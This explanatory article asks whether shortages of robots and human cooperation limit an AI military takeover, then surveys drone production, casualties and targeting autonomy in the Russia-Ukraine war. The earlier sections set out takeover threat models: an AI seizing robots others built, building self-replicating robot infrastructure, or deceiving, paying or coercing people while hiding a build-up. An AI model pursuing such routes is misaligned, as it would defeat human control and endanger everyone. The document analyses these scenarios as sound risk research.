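# Drones, Military Robots and the Physical Limits on an AI Military Takeover

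## What would an AI need armed force for, and why might robots be the limit?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes. A military takeover is one that relies on armed force or the threat of it. Neither has happened, and researchers disagree about whether either could. Some of the doubt is about physical work. Software cannot carry a rifle, guard a bridge or replace a transformer in a substation, and the machines that might do such work are scarce and need people to look after them. Some writers therefore argue that a shortage of these machines, rather than of intelligence, limits an AI military takeover. This claim, the physical bottleneck, is about factories, batteries and supply lines as much as about AI, so it can be tested against existing evidence. Russia and Ukraine have fought each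 other with large numbers of drones and ground robots, and other armed forces are buying such machines.

### What counts as a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "AI takeover" only for cases in which AI systems themselves actively seize power and disempower humanity by doing so. This definition excludes an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group of people seizes power with AI in place of human supporters, even if the weapons are the same. It also excludes a slow drift in which the world grows too complex for people to steer.

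People could lose power to AI in several ways, which might require very different amounts of force. Bales calls it domination when AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not, and incapacitation when people lose the means to find food and shelter and build a decent life. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It might happen without armed force if AI systems already ran most of the economy and most governments, whereas dominating several billion unwilling people would probably take an army. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

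The usual argument that an AI would seek power is that some systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, and money, technology and influence help with almost any goal. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably but thinks the possibility deserves study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader term, loss of control, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that offers the opportunity. In February 2026 the report found that AI systems showed early signs of the required capability but did not yet have it, and that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of loss of control. The physical bottleneck mostly limits opportunity, because an AI with both the capability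 and the propensity could still lack the physical means to fight.

### Four uses of armed force

Force does several jobs, and a machine that is good at one of them may be useless for another.

Destroying targets is the easiest use of force to hand to a machine, because the machine need not survive the attack. But destruction alone falls far short of control. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, described how a small team studied whether an AI could exterminate humanity. They judged that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors able to rebuild. An AI with great destructive power could still make threats, which may be enough to make people obey if the AI can survive retaliation.

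Defeating an army means destroying its soldiers and equipment faster than it can replace them, while replacing one's own losses. That takes reconnaissance, transport, repair and production, kept up for months or years against an enemy who adapts.

Holding territory requires people or machines on the ground to watch crossroads, search buildings, keep supply roads open and make unwilling people obey. A machine doing this work must last for weeks in mud and cold, distinguish a farmer from a fighter, and get fuel or a charged battery when it runs low.

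The remaining job is specific to an AI, which must protect the machines it runs on. Guerrillas can scatter and live off the land, but an AI needs chips and a constant supply of power. Alexey Turchin points out in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI dependent on a few data centres is exposed to airstrikes, sabotage, shutdown codes and power cuts. The work would continue after a military victory, because equipment wears out and somebody has to make the spare parts.

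A takeover by threat might require only the power to destroy and the protection of data centres, but a takeover that met determined resistance would require all four.

### The machines, and the people who control them

Most of the uncrewed machines that armies use are simpler than the word "robot" suggests. A drone is usually an uncrewed aircraft. The first-person-view (FPV) drone, which appears throughout the evidence from Ukraine, is a small, cheap aircraft that usually carries an explosive and makes a single flight. Its operator (the person who flies, drives or supervises an uncrewed machine) steers it through its onboard camera. Reconnaissance drones find targets and help others to aim. Larger multi-rotor drones drop bombs or deliver supplies, then return for another load. Long-range attack drones resemble small aeroplanes, fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on arrival, and interceptor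 drones bring down other drones. The expensive end of the range includes reusable aircraft that carry missiles. Navies have uncrewed boats.

A ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle, used mostly to carry supplies, evacuate wounded soldiers, lay mines or fire a weapon. Aircraft can strike a village but cannot occupy it for long, so soldiers do most of that work and ground robots do a small part.

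Human involvement in an attack varies between systems and sometimes changes from minute to minute during a flight. Most cases fit one of four levels.

| Level of human control | Who chooses the target | When a person could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The operator, who also steers and fires | At any moment until impact |
| Human approval of each attack | The operator; software may search, suggest or steer | Before each attack |
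| Human supervision | The machine, while an operator watches | During the attack, if the operator reacts in time |
| Full autonomy | The machine | Before someone activates it |

Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, normally belongs in the second row because a human has already picked the target. Jamming blocks the radio or satellite signals a drone uses for control and navigation, which gives armies a reason to move down the table to machines that can work without those signals.

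The most widely cited official definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a directive issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, so the last two rows of the table both count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current version drops "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is largely unchanged.

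In public debate, people routinely conflate these categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). American policy does not require a "human in the loop", as Michael Horowitz (2025) explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although people often assume it does. The phrase never appeared in the policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

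All these definitions cover only how a weapon selects and attacks a target. A drone that picks out and attacks a tank on its own can qualify as fully autonomous, even if people assembled it, charged it, drove it to the front and decided to launch it. An army of such weapons could still stop operating within days if its mechanics and drivers left.

### The bottleneck argument in five premises

The argument that an AI could not take over by force rests on five steps:

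1. A takeover needs force, because most people would resist it.
2. Force needs people or robots to carry it out.
3. People would refuse to fight or work for the AI.
4. Robots are too few, and depend too much on people, to take their place.
5. People would see an attempt to build a robot force and stop it.

If all five hold, greater intelligence does not help. The premises come from writers who had somewhat different targets in view.

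The best-known version is journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world* (2023), published in the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee granted that intelligence helps a would-be conqueror but wrote that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources". A rogue AI would begin with none of these. One commenter on the article argued that Europeans overcame the peoples of North America with weapons they had brought with them, and would have needed decades to make any if they had landed without tools or guns.

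Turchin accepts the second premise, that force needs robots, only for an AI that means to outlive humanity. To rule a world without people, an AI would need robotic infrastructure that runs without them. Turchin allows that an AI could instead enslave people and rule over them, which would not require such infrastructure. An AI could also kill everyone without robots and perish itself.

Lee's argument about refusal rests mainly on how persuasion works. People trust those they know, and they are easier to win over face to face than by telephone or in writing. Lee wrote in a later Understanding AI article that an AI starts with no friends and cannot meet anybody in person. A 2022 critique of takeover scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, reached a similar view from the examples of Napoleon and Genghis Khan, whose followers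 obeyed out of loyalty to a commander they could see. An AI might hire a human front man, but it would then depend on his loyalty. Governments could freeze its money if it relied on bribes, and blockade any territory it held.

The premise about robots concerns both how many there are and what they can do. Lee wrote in 2023 that few if any robots had the dexterity to mend overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Lee's view had changed little three years later in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR. Lee argued there that automation so often stops just short of completion because a robot does 99% of a task and a person on the spot has to do the rest. If a mine in Chile needs a human for one awkward job, that human must be in Chile. A modern economy depends on so many mines, forests, cable ducts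 and crawl spaces that the number of people needed becomes very large, though Lee would not commit to a figure.

Lee discussed the last premise, about detection, most fully in replies to readers. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested that a large population of AIs could "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization". Lee asked what the AIs would do, given a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would go to the authorities. A deserted island has no ports or airfields, and somebody would notice the ships. Small secret workshops might produce a stock of light weapons, but Lee thought a global war would also require heavy equipment from large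 plants.

According to the 2022 critique, such equipment is also slow to make, even when it is built openly. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out. Turchin likewise expected humans to notice a conventional robotic build-up and attack it before it was finished.

Lee said the argument was against a fast takeover by an AI that starts from nothing. Lee conceded to one reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them. To prevent this, Lee proposed keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure.

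### Four ways round the premises

That remedy depends on governments, and they may not choose it. If states hand armed force to machines because a rival has done so or because soldiers are scarce, the robot force is built openly, with permits, budgets and a willing workforce. Nobody stops the build-up, because the people who would have stopped it are paying for it. How far this can go depends on whether the machines still need large numbers of operators, mechanics and drivers, any of whom could refuse an order.

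An AI might also gain control of robots that others built and still believe to be theirs. In RAND exercises on such a scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played senior American officials facing a massive cyberattack. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The agents controlled robots and drones, as well as water and power systems. Many players thought that existing means of response would be inadequate. The exercises assumed a loss of control in order to study the reaction, so they provide no evidence of how likely such a loss is.

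A third possibility is that AI builds its own robots, and those robots build more. This most directly challenges the premise that robots are few and dependent on people. The end point would be self-sufficient AI, with enough robots, factories, mines and power plants to maintain and expand itself without human labour. The dispute is mostly about how many years the first capable machines would take to multiply, and what people would be doing in the meantime.

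Finally, an AI could work through people by paying, deceiving or threatening them, as Karnofsky imagined in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*. Whether this would work depends mainly on how many people it needed. Lee's picture of mass refusal is most plausible if the AI has to command millions. But automation lowers the number, and Cotra observes that once a few thousand or a few hundred people are enough to keep the machines going, a small group of defectors or coerced workers matters a great deal.

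## How much of the war in Ukraine is fought with drones?

Some kinds of robots are too few to fight a war, but small flying drones are not. Russia and Ukraine each build them by the million, and by Ukrainian counts they cause most of Russia's casualties. People still assemble, carry and launch these drones, so the war cannot show how an army without people would fare. It does show how many cheap weapons a country can make while under attack, and how much such weapons contribute to winning.

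### How many drones each side makes

Ukraine made about 800,000 military drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Deputy defence minister Serhiy Boev announced at a NATO conference that Ukraine planned to make 7 million in 2026. The same article cites a Bloomberg estimate that the United States was making about 100,000 combat drones a year.

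Other totals for Ukraine in 2026 run as high as 10 million, mostly because they count different things. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gave the capacity of the country's factories. President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a higher figure in July, reported in Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). In late November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated the year's actual production in an interview, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026).

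| Figure for 2026 | What it counts | Which drones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Planned output | All military drones | Boev, in Euromaidan Press |
| More than 8 million | Factory capacity | FPV drones only | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| 8–9 million | One soldier's estimate of output | FPV drones only | Firsov, in RBC-Ukraine |
| 10 million | Annual output, or possibly capacity | All drones | Zelensky, in Struck-Feshchenko |

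Zelensky said that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and will make 20 million. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) describes the 10 million as capacity in one place and production in another. A factory without orders or parts may produce nothing, whatever its capacity. Firsov's estimate excludes bombers, winged drones and interceptors, so if it is right, total output is probably close to Zelensky's 10 million and well above Boev's plan. That would mean Ukraine has at least doubled its production again.

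The number of drones that reach the army is smaller. In December 2025 the defence minister expected the armed forces to receive 3 million FPV drones that year, nearly two and a half times as many as in 2024, according to Zadorozhnyy's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). The state procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of them. By October 2026 the agency had ordered 54% more FPV drones than in the whole of 2025, and deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Міноборони у рази збільшило поставки дронів Силам оборони* (2026). Powers's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports the same announcement, but the ministry was describing orders and deliveries, not production, and a 3.7-fold rise is an increase of 270%, not 370%. Both articles give ratios without totals, so neither shows how many drones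 the army received.

Even with millions of drones, units can run short. Before the 2026 increase, the Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish research institute, estimated that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed around 2,500, Euromaidan Press reported.

Russia does not publish detailed production figures, so most of the totals come from Ukraine. Ukraine's General Staff expected Russia to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). In May the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia planned to make 7.3 million, plus 7.8 million drone warheads and other payloads. That is about 20,000 FPV drones a day (The Moscow Times, 2026).

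Russia's own claims are lower but of the same order of magnitude. Denis Manturov, a first deputy prime minister, said in June 2026 that Russian companies could supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, a number that had taken them a month to make in 2023, according to the state news agency TASS. That rate would be about 5.5 million a year. Like the Ukrainian estimate of a Russian plan, the claim doesn't show how many drones the companies actually deliver. Two years earlier the defence minister had claimed nearly 4,000 a day, according to the defence publisher Janes (2024). *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), a July report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, carries another official statement that points to rapid growth.

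The long-range drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities are a separate category, small enough that adding them to the FPV total would barely change it. *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* (Litnarovych, 2026) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence expected Russia to build 110,000 long-range drones of all types in 2026, about 60,000 of them strike drones.

### Drones' share of the losses

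In January 2026 the Ukrainian security council attributed 60% of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones alone. It did not define "losses" or explain how the share was measured.

Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 27 October that drones of all kinds had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The ministry says that units record every case on video in Delta, the army's combat information system, and that Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, verifies it. For September, the ministry counted 32,739 such casualties, about 70% of the General Staff's total of 46,230 from all weapons.

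Both numbers come from one of the warring parties. Video is good evidence that a drone hit somebody but weaker evidence of how badly it hurt them. Ukrainian units also earn points for verified hits, which they exchange for more drones and other equipment. This encourages careful filming but also exaggerated claims, and two crews may film the same wounded man. The General Staff's total is harder to check because it includes casualties from shells, mines and bullets, which carry no cameras. The drones' true share is above 70% if that total is too high, and lower if the drone count contains duplicates. The evidence makes it believable that drones now cause most Russian casualties, but the exact percentage is not reliable. Rushton writes that drones cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides, though the ministry's figures cover only Russian ones.

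Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in September that drones carried out more than 95% of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure counts strikes rather than casualties, and many strikes hit equipment while some hit nothing of value. In the summer, while still minister, Fedorov had said that drones had struck more than 800,000 verified targets in 2026, including guns, depots, vehicles and ground robots, and had killed or seriously wounded about 167,000 soldiers over the same period. TechRadar cautioned that such figures are difficult to verify independently while the fighting continues.

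The casualty count also gives a rough idea of how many drones this kind of war consumes. At the January–October rate, Ukrainian drones would kill or severely wound about 370,000 Russian soldiers in a year. If Firsov's production estimate is right, Ukraine builds more than twenty FPV drones for each of these casualties. Some of those drones destroy equipment, while others miss, malfunction, are jammed or are still in storage.

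The number of Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones each month has not risen during 2026 either. The monthly figures in h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026) range from a low of 26,204 in February to a high of 33,989 in March. September's figure was slightly below March's, although drone deliveries were far above the previous year's. One likely reason is that Russian troops have adapted and now offer fewer and smaller targets.

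### The zone where movement is deadly

Artillery could already reach 20 kilometres behind the front before anyone flew an FPV drone that far, but its crews had to locate a target first and usually fired many shells to hit it. Drones combine constant observation with a cheap weapon that an operator can steer after a moving target.

According to Firsov, screens in the command post continuously show a brigade or battalion commander who is moving and where, using pictures from reconnaissance drones, and an FPV drone can then catch almost anybody. Soldiers call the area where this happens the kill zone. In September 2026 a Ukrainian military spokesperson, Viktor Trehubov, said that it reached a depth of 20 kilometres and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. A tank near the front is easy to see, and a drone that costs a tiny fraction of its price can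 disable it. The security council refers to kill zones in certain sectors, so the depth presumably varies a good deal along the line.

Drones can cover so much ground partly because there are so many of them. In June, ThePrint published a calculation that Russian output, as estimated by Syrskyi, would supply about 17 FPV drones per kilometre per day along an active front of roughly 1,200 kilometres. This average assumes that every drone built reaches the front. Commanders can send many more to a sector where an attack is under way.

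Infantry tactics have changed in response to drones. Early in the war Russian troops attacked in groups of 30 to 50, Firsov said, and now they attack in groups of two to four. Small groups are harder to spot and lose fewer men to any one strike, but they also bring little firepower and cannot hold much ground. Russian military bloggers informally estimate that soldiers who reach the worst parts of the front survive for 20 to 35 minutes on average, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026).

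Wounded soldiers are in particular danger. In most modern wars, far more soldiers have been wounded than killed, but Ukrainian commanders say that up to 70% of Russian casualties are now deaths, according to *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, an article from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media. A plausible cause is that rescuers and ambulances must cross the same watched ground as everyone else.

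Ukraine hopes to make the zone deeper. Boev told the NATO conference that the next step was to extend it from 20 to 100 kilometres by striking further into the Russian rear, where supplies and headquarters are. This requires drones that are bigger and more expensive than ordinary FPV drones, so the millions of small ones are not enough on their own.

### What drones have not done

Drones have not given either side a quick victory. Euromaidan Press credits them with helping to stop Russia from meeting its aims and describes the result as a prolonged stalemate.

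Part of the explanation is that both armies have drones. In April 2026, Ukraine's General Staff claimed an advantage of only 1.3 to 1 in strike drones. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, quoted in ThePrint, says Ukraine has usually innovated first, but Russia copies what works and produces it in quantity. Russia has sometimes led as well. In some of its units, 30–50% of FPV drones trailed an optical fibre, which ordinary jamming cannot interrupt, when the Ukrainian share was closer to 15%. Such advantages seldom last long enough to decide a war. The situation would be different if only the attacker had drones, or if the defender had no time to adapt, but the fighting in Ukraine offers little evidence about those cases.

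Drones also favour the defender, who can hide under cover and wait for an attacker to move into view. Firsov counts this as a Ukrainian advantage because it lets Ukraine control the line of contact and hinder a Russian advance. It works against Ukraine when Ukrainian troops try to retake ground.

Heavy losses have not stopped the Russian army from attacking, either. By late October 2026 the Ukrainian General Staff put Russia's total casualties since the full-scale invasion at about 1.58 million, and it reported a daily record of 2,250 on 22 October. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, linked the October rise to covert mobilisation in Russia putting more men at the front. These are Ukrainian claims, but the continuing assaults show that drones are not yet killing and wounding soldiers faster than Russia can replace them.

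Russia's long-range drone campaign has likewise not stopped Ukraine from fighting. Long-range drones have let Russia supplement a far smaller stock of cruise missiles and keep up its attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, according to an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies cited by The Moscow Times.

Older weapons are still used alongside drones. FPV drones spread in 2023 because Ukraine was short of artillery shells, according to the security council, and they took over part of artillery's role. But Ukraine's plans for 2026 included longer-range artillery, and Boev listed artillery ammunition, along with drones and air defence, among the items that should take about 80% of a $120 billion budget. Even by the defence ministry's figures, about 30% of Russian casualties in September were not caused by drones.

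Infantry is the hardest part of an army to replace with machines. Russia wants territory, and Firsov said that only infantry assaults can take it, which is why Russian soldiers keep entering the kill zone. But in April 2026 RBC-Ukraine described an earlier operation in which Ukrainian forces seized an enemy position with drones and ground robots and no infantry.

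## Which parts of a drone attack can run without a human?

An attack without infantry can still involve many people. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Operators steered the machines remotely, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers. Whether a robot force could do without those operators depends on how many stages of an attack software can handle.

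| Stage | What software can do | How common this is | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Take off by itself | In development for small strike drones | Plan the mission, prepare the drone and start it |
| Navigation | Follow a route without satellite signals | Routine on long-range drones, less so on FPV drones | Choose the route; fly most FPV drones by hand |
| Search | Flag activity in video, sound and text | Routine as an aid to analysts | Watch much of the video and decide where to look |
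| Recognition | Mark and classify likely targets | In growing use | Check what the software has marked |
| Decision to attack | Attack whatever it recognises | A few reported cases | Choose the target |
| Final approach | Steer to a chosen target | In use with dozens of units | Lock on, and sometimes correct the aim |
| Damage assessment | Help to sort the footage | Limited | Judge whether the target still works |

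### Getting to the target area

Launching is still mostly manual work. Soldiers carry an FPV drone towards the front, prepare it and launch it. Long-range drones need less carrying but far more planning. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that can hit targets more than 1,200 kilometres away, told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages describing the mission minute by minute. The route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences. AI could probably take over this planning sooner than the physical work of carrying drones to the front.

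The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance systems, is planning sentry drones that would take off on their own when their cameras spot an enemy drone. Somebody would still have to put them in place and keep their batteries charged.

A drone normally works out its position from satellite signals, which both armies jam. Visual navigation uses a camera instead. One method compares the ground below with stored pictures whose coordinates are known. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026). A computer the size of a credit card can now do the job. Russia's Geran attack drones use Google map imagery for it, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). The other method follows features on the ground from one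 video frame to the next and adds up the drone's movements since its last known position. Small errors accumulate, so the position estimate needs regular correction from other sensors.

These methods suit different heights. Matching against satellite pictures works best for aircraft that fly high, because the pictures show the ground from above. Low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent set of reference images, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former US Army aviation officer. Following ground features is easier close to the ground. The American manufacturer Skydio could at first do it reliably only below 30 metres, and later raised the limit to 300.

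Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on defence technology, said in December 2026 that Russia's new optical and inertial navigation still needed work (InternetUA, 2026, *Нові технології російських дронів*).

### Finding and recognising a target

Operators fly most FPV drones to targets that somebody else has found, usually with a reconnaissance drone. Finding targets is difficult because of the volume of material. The Delta system takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day. Software ranks the live video streams by how much is happening in them, so analysts spend less time looking at empty fields. When CSIS conducted its interviews, people still did most of the classifying and logging of what the videos showed.

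Automation has gone further with sound and text. Zvook, a network of microphones covering about 20,000 square kilometres, distinguishes drones from helicopters and cruise missiles by their noise. Its alerts usually reach Delta within 12 seconds, and 1.6% of them are false. The founder of Griselda, a system that transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian calls and soldiers' messages, estimates that it cuts human labour by 99%.

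Target recognition runs on the drone itself. A neural network detects objects in the camera image that might matter, classifies each as, for example, a "tank" or "person", and tracks it from frame to frame. Developers train the network on labelled combat footage, and Ukraine's defence ministry lets approved companies use parts of its own collection. Several small models, each trained for one kind of camera or target, have proved more accurate than one large model and also fit on a cheap chip.

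CSIS found that the distance at which drones recognise targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. This can be farther than the operator can make out a target. A user quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) said that the operator may not see the target at all, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square around it.

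### The decision and the last 500 metres

Normally, a person then chooses what to attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight of a Fourth Law drone. The pilot flew towards a moving car and selected it on a screen. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the controls and it flew itself to the car. Staff told NPR that humans always select the target, and CSIS also found that Ukrainian forces left this decision to people.

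How much the operator contributes varies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned in a 2025 study, cited by Molfar and AIN, that operators may trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement, especially when suggestions come too fast to check. An operator who approves a square the software has drawn around something he cannot identify has formally made the decision, but the software largely selected the target.

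Removing the person altogether takes little extra software. A drone that can recognise a tank and fly to it only needs a rule to attack the tanks it recognises. Molfar and AIN argue that the necessary hardware and programs already exist. They are probably right that such a weapon can be built, but that doesn't establish how often it would make mistakes.

Terminal guidance is the most mature of these functions. In the Fourth Law's version, which dozens of Ukrainian units use, the onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. One algorithm tracks the target in the picture while another flies the drone. This avoids the delay in the radio link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres from the place the pilot is steering towards.

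Locking on to the target also defeats the small jammers that protect valuable equipment. These typically work within 200 to 300 metres, and the drone locks on from farther away. The pilot can still adjust the aim while the radio link works, but nobody can call off the attack once it fails.

Long-range drones were behind FPV drones in this respect when CSIS studied them. One long-range drone, the Lyutyi, could fly parts of its route alone, but an operator guided most of its final approach.

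A one-way drone destroys its own camera on impact, so another drone usually has to film the result for a person to assess. Thermal cameras help because they show whether a vehicle has been running recently. Steckler says an autonomous drone would have to make certain judgements reliably, including whether a vehicle is a wreck or still works. A force that got this wrong would waste drones on wrecks and fail to attack working guns.

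### Jamming and the fibre-optic alternative

Russian jamming along the border covers a strip about 60 kilometres wide, according to CSIS, and Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings also block radio signals, particularly when a drone descends towards its target. A drone that can finish the attack without a signal avoids these problems, so an army may adopt autonomy regardless of what its generals think about machines deciding whom to kill.

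Fibre-optic cable solves much of the same problem and keeps the operator in control. The drone unwinds a glass fibre that carries video one way and commands the other, and the link works even when the drone is behind a hill. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine use such cables. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and the drone can fly no further than the length of the fibre.

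No cable is long enough to control a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres, and an operator can steer one only through satellites or a chain of relays. Molfar and AIN argue that this is why Russia wants autonomy in its long-range weapons. Without autonomy or a link to an operator, a long-range drone can hit only places whose coordinates somebody knew in advance. A drone that searches for its own targets could also attack moving trains or convoys.

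Controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable leaves a human operator who can refuse an order, while autonomy does not. The cable gives armies a reason to keep their pilots for now, but a computer on the ground could technically replace them, and it could be far more powerful than any computer a small drone can carry.

### What guidance adds and what it costs

The most widely quoted estimate of the benefit, from the CSIS study, is that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Steckler describes this as the share that reach their target. At those rates, an army that wanted 1,000 drones to arrive would have to send about 1,250 to 1,430 with autonomous navigation, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 without it.

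CSIS puts the improvement at three to four times, though the ranges it gives imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. It also reports that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine, which is consistent with the higher figures.

These numbers are estimates from interviews. Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell guidance systems. CSIS also did not compare guided and unguided drones against the same targets under the same jamming. A drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, because drones hit within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may be enough only to disable a tank.

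How much guidance helps depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS found that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. For those pilots, a rise to 70–80% multiplies the success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. Guidance helps beginners most, and it also shortens their training. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

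CSIS gives a price of $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's guidance module, while Steckler, about a year and a half later, gives $300 for the company's modules. The higher figure may be for a newer or more complete product, or the lower one may leave something out. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts the small computer in some Russian autonomous weapons at about $100, not including the camera and software.

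Even a $300 guidance module usually pays for itself. Suppose a drone without guidance costs $500 (Steckler puts most of Ukraine's expendable drones below $1,000). If 20% of these drones reach their targets, 1,000 arrivals cost $2.5 million. With the module and a 70% success rate, they cost about $1.14 million. An expert pilot who already succeeds half the time can get 1,000 arrivals for $1 million without the module. For that pilot, a $300 module would not pay for itself, but a $100 one would.

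Fitting a $300 module to each of the 7 million drones Ukraine planned to make in 2026 would cost $2.1 billion, less than 2% of the $120 billion budget Serhiy Boev described. So price alone does not explain why so many drones still fly without one. In 2024 Ukraine ordered its first 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of that year's output. Adapting a new drone design to one of the guidance kits took several weeks to a month, and some drones needed their cheap analogue cameras replaced with digital ones. According to Steckler, many FPV drones had some AI on board by August 2026, but most were still only as effective as their pilots.

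### Evidence that drones already choose targets

The most direct claim of a fully autonomous attack comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He says that in a test in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine, ten Ukrainian drones cut their radio links, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. The story became public on 10 June 2026, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

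The claim is technically plausible, since the drones would have needed only functions that Ukrainian companies were already selling or testing. But a developer benefits from being seen as the first, and drones that send no video leave little evidence. CSIS, which conducted interviews around the same time, reported that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. However, its interviewees might not have known about a single secret test, or might not have disclosed it.

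Evidence about Russian drones comes mostly from Ukraine. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian strike drone, could search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can tell from a wreck that a drone carried a computer capable of this, but it is much harder for them to establish whether the software or a person picked the target on that flight.

Beskrestnov described a case from the summer of 2026 in which a Molniya, a cheap Russian winged drone, attacked a Ukrainian military site. He said it carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. His account was reported by Life.ru (2026), a Russian tabloid with an incentive to praise Russian weapons. If he was right, nobody could have steered the drone or called it back after launch. A person may still have assigned the target beforehand, in which case the drone did not choose it.

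In early December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones, some of which used autonomous guidance. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported 35 of them on 2 December and counted ten dead, while Zelensky said eight people had died. The next day a drone hit a shopping centre and killed at least four people. The Financial Times (2026), in a report republished by Vlasti.net, found that Russia increasingly uses AI target detection over the city to get round jamming.

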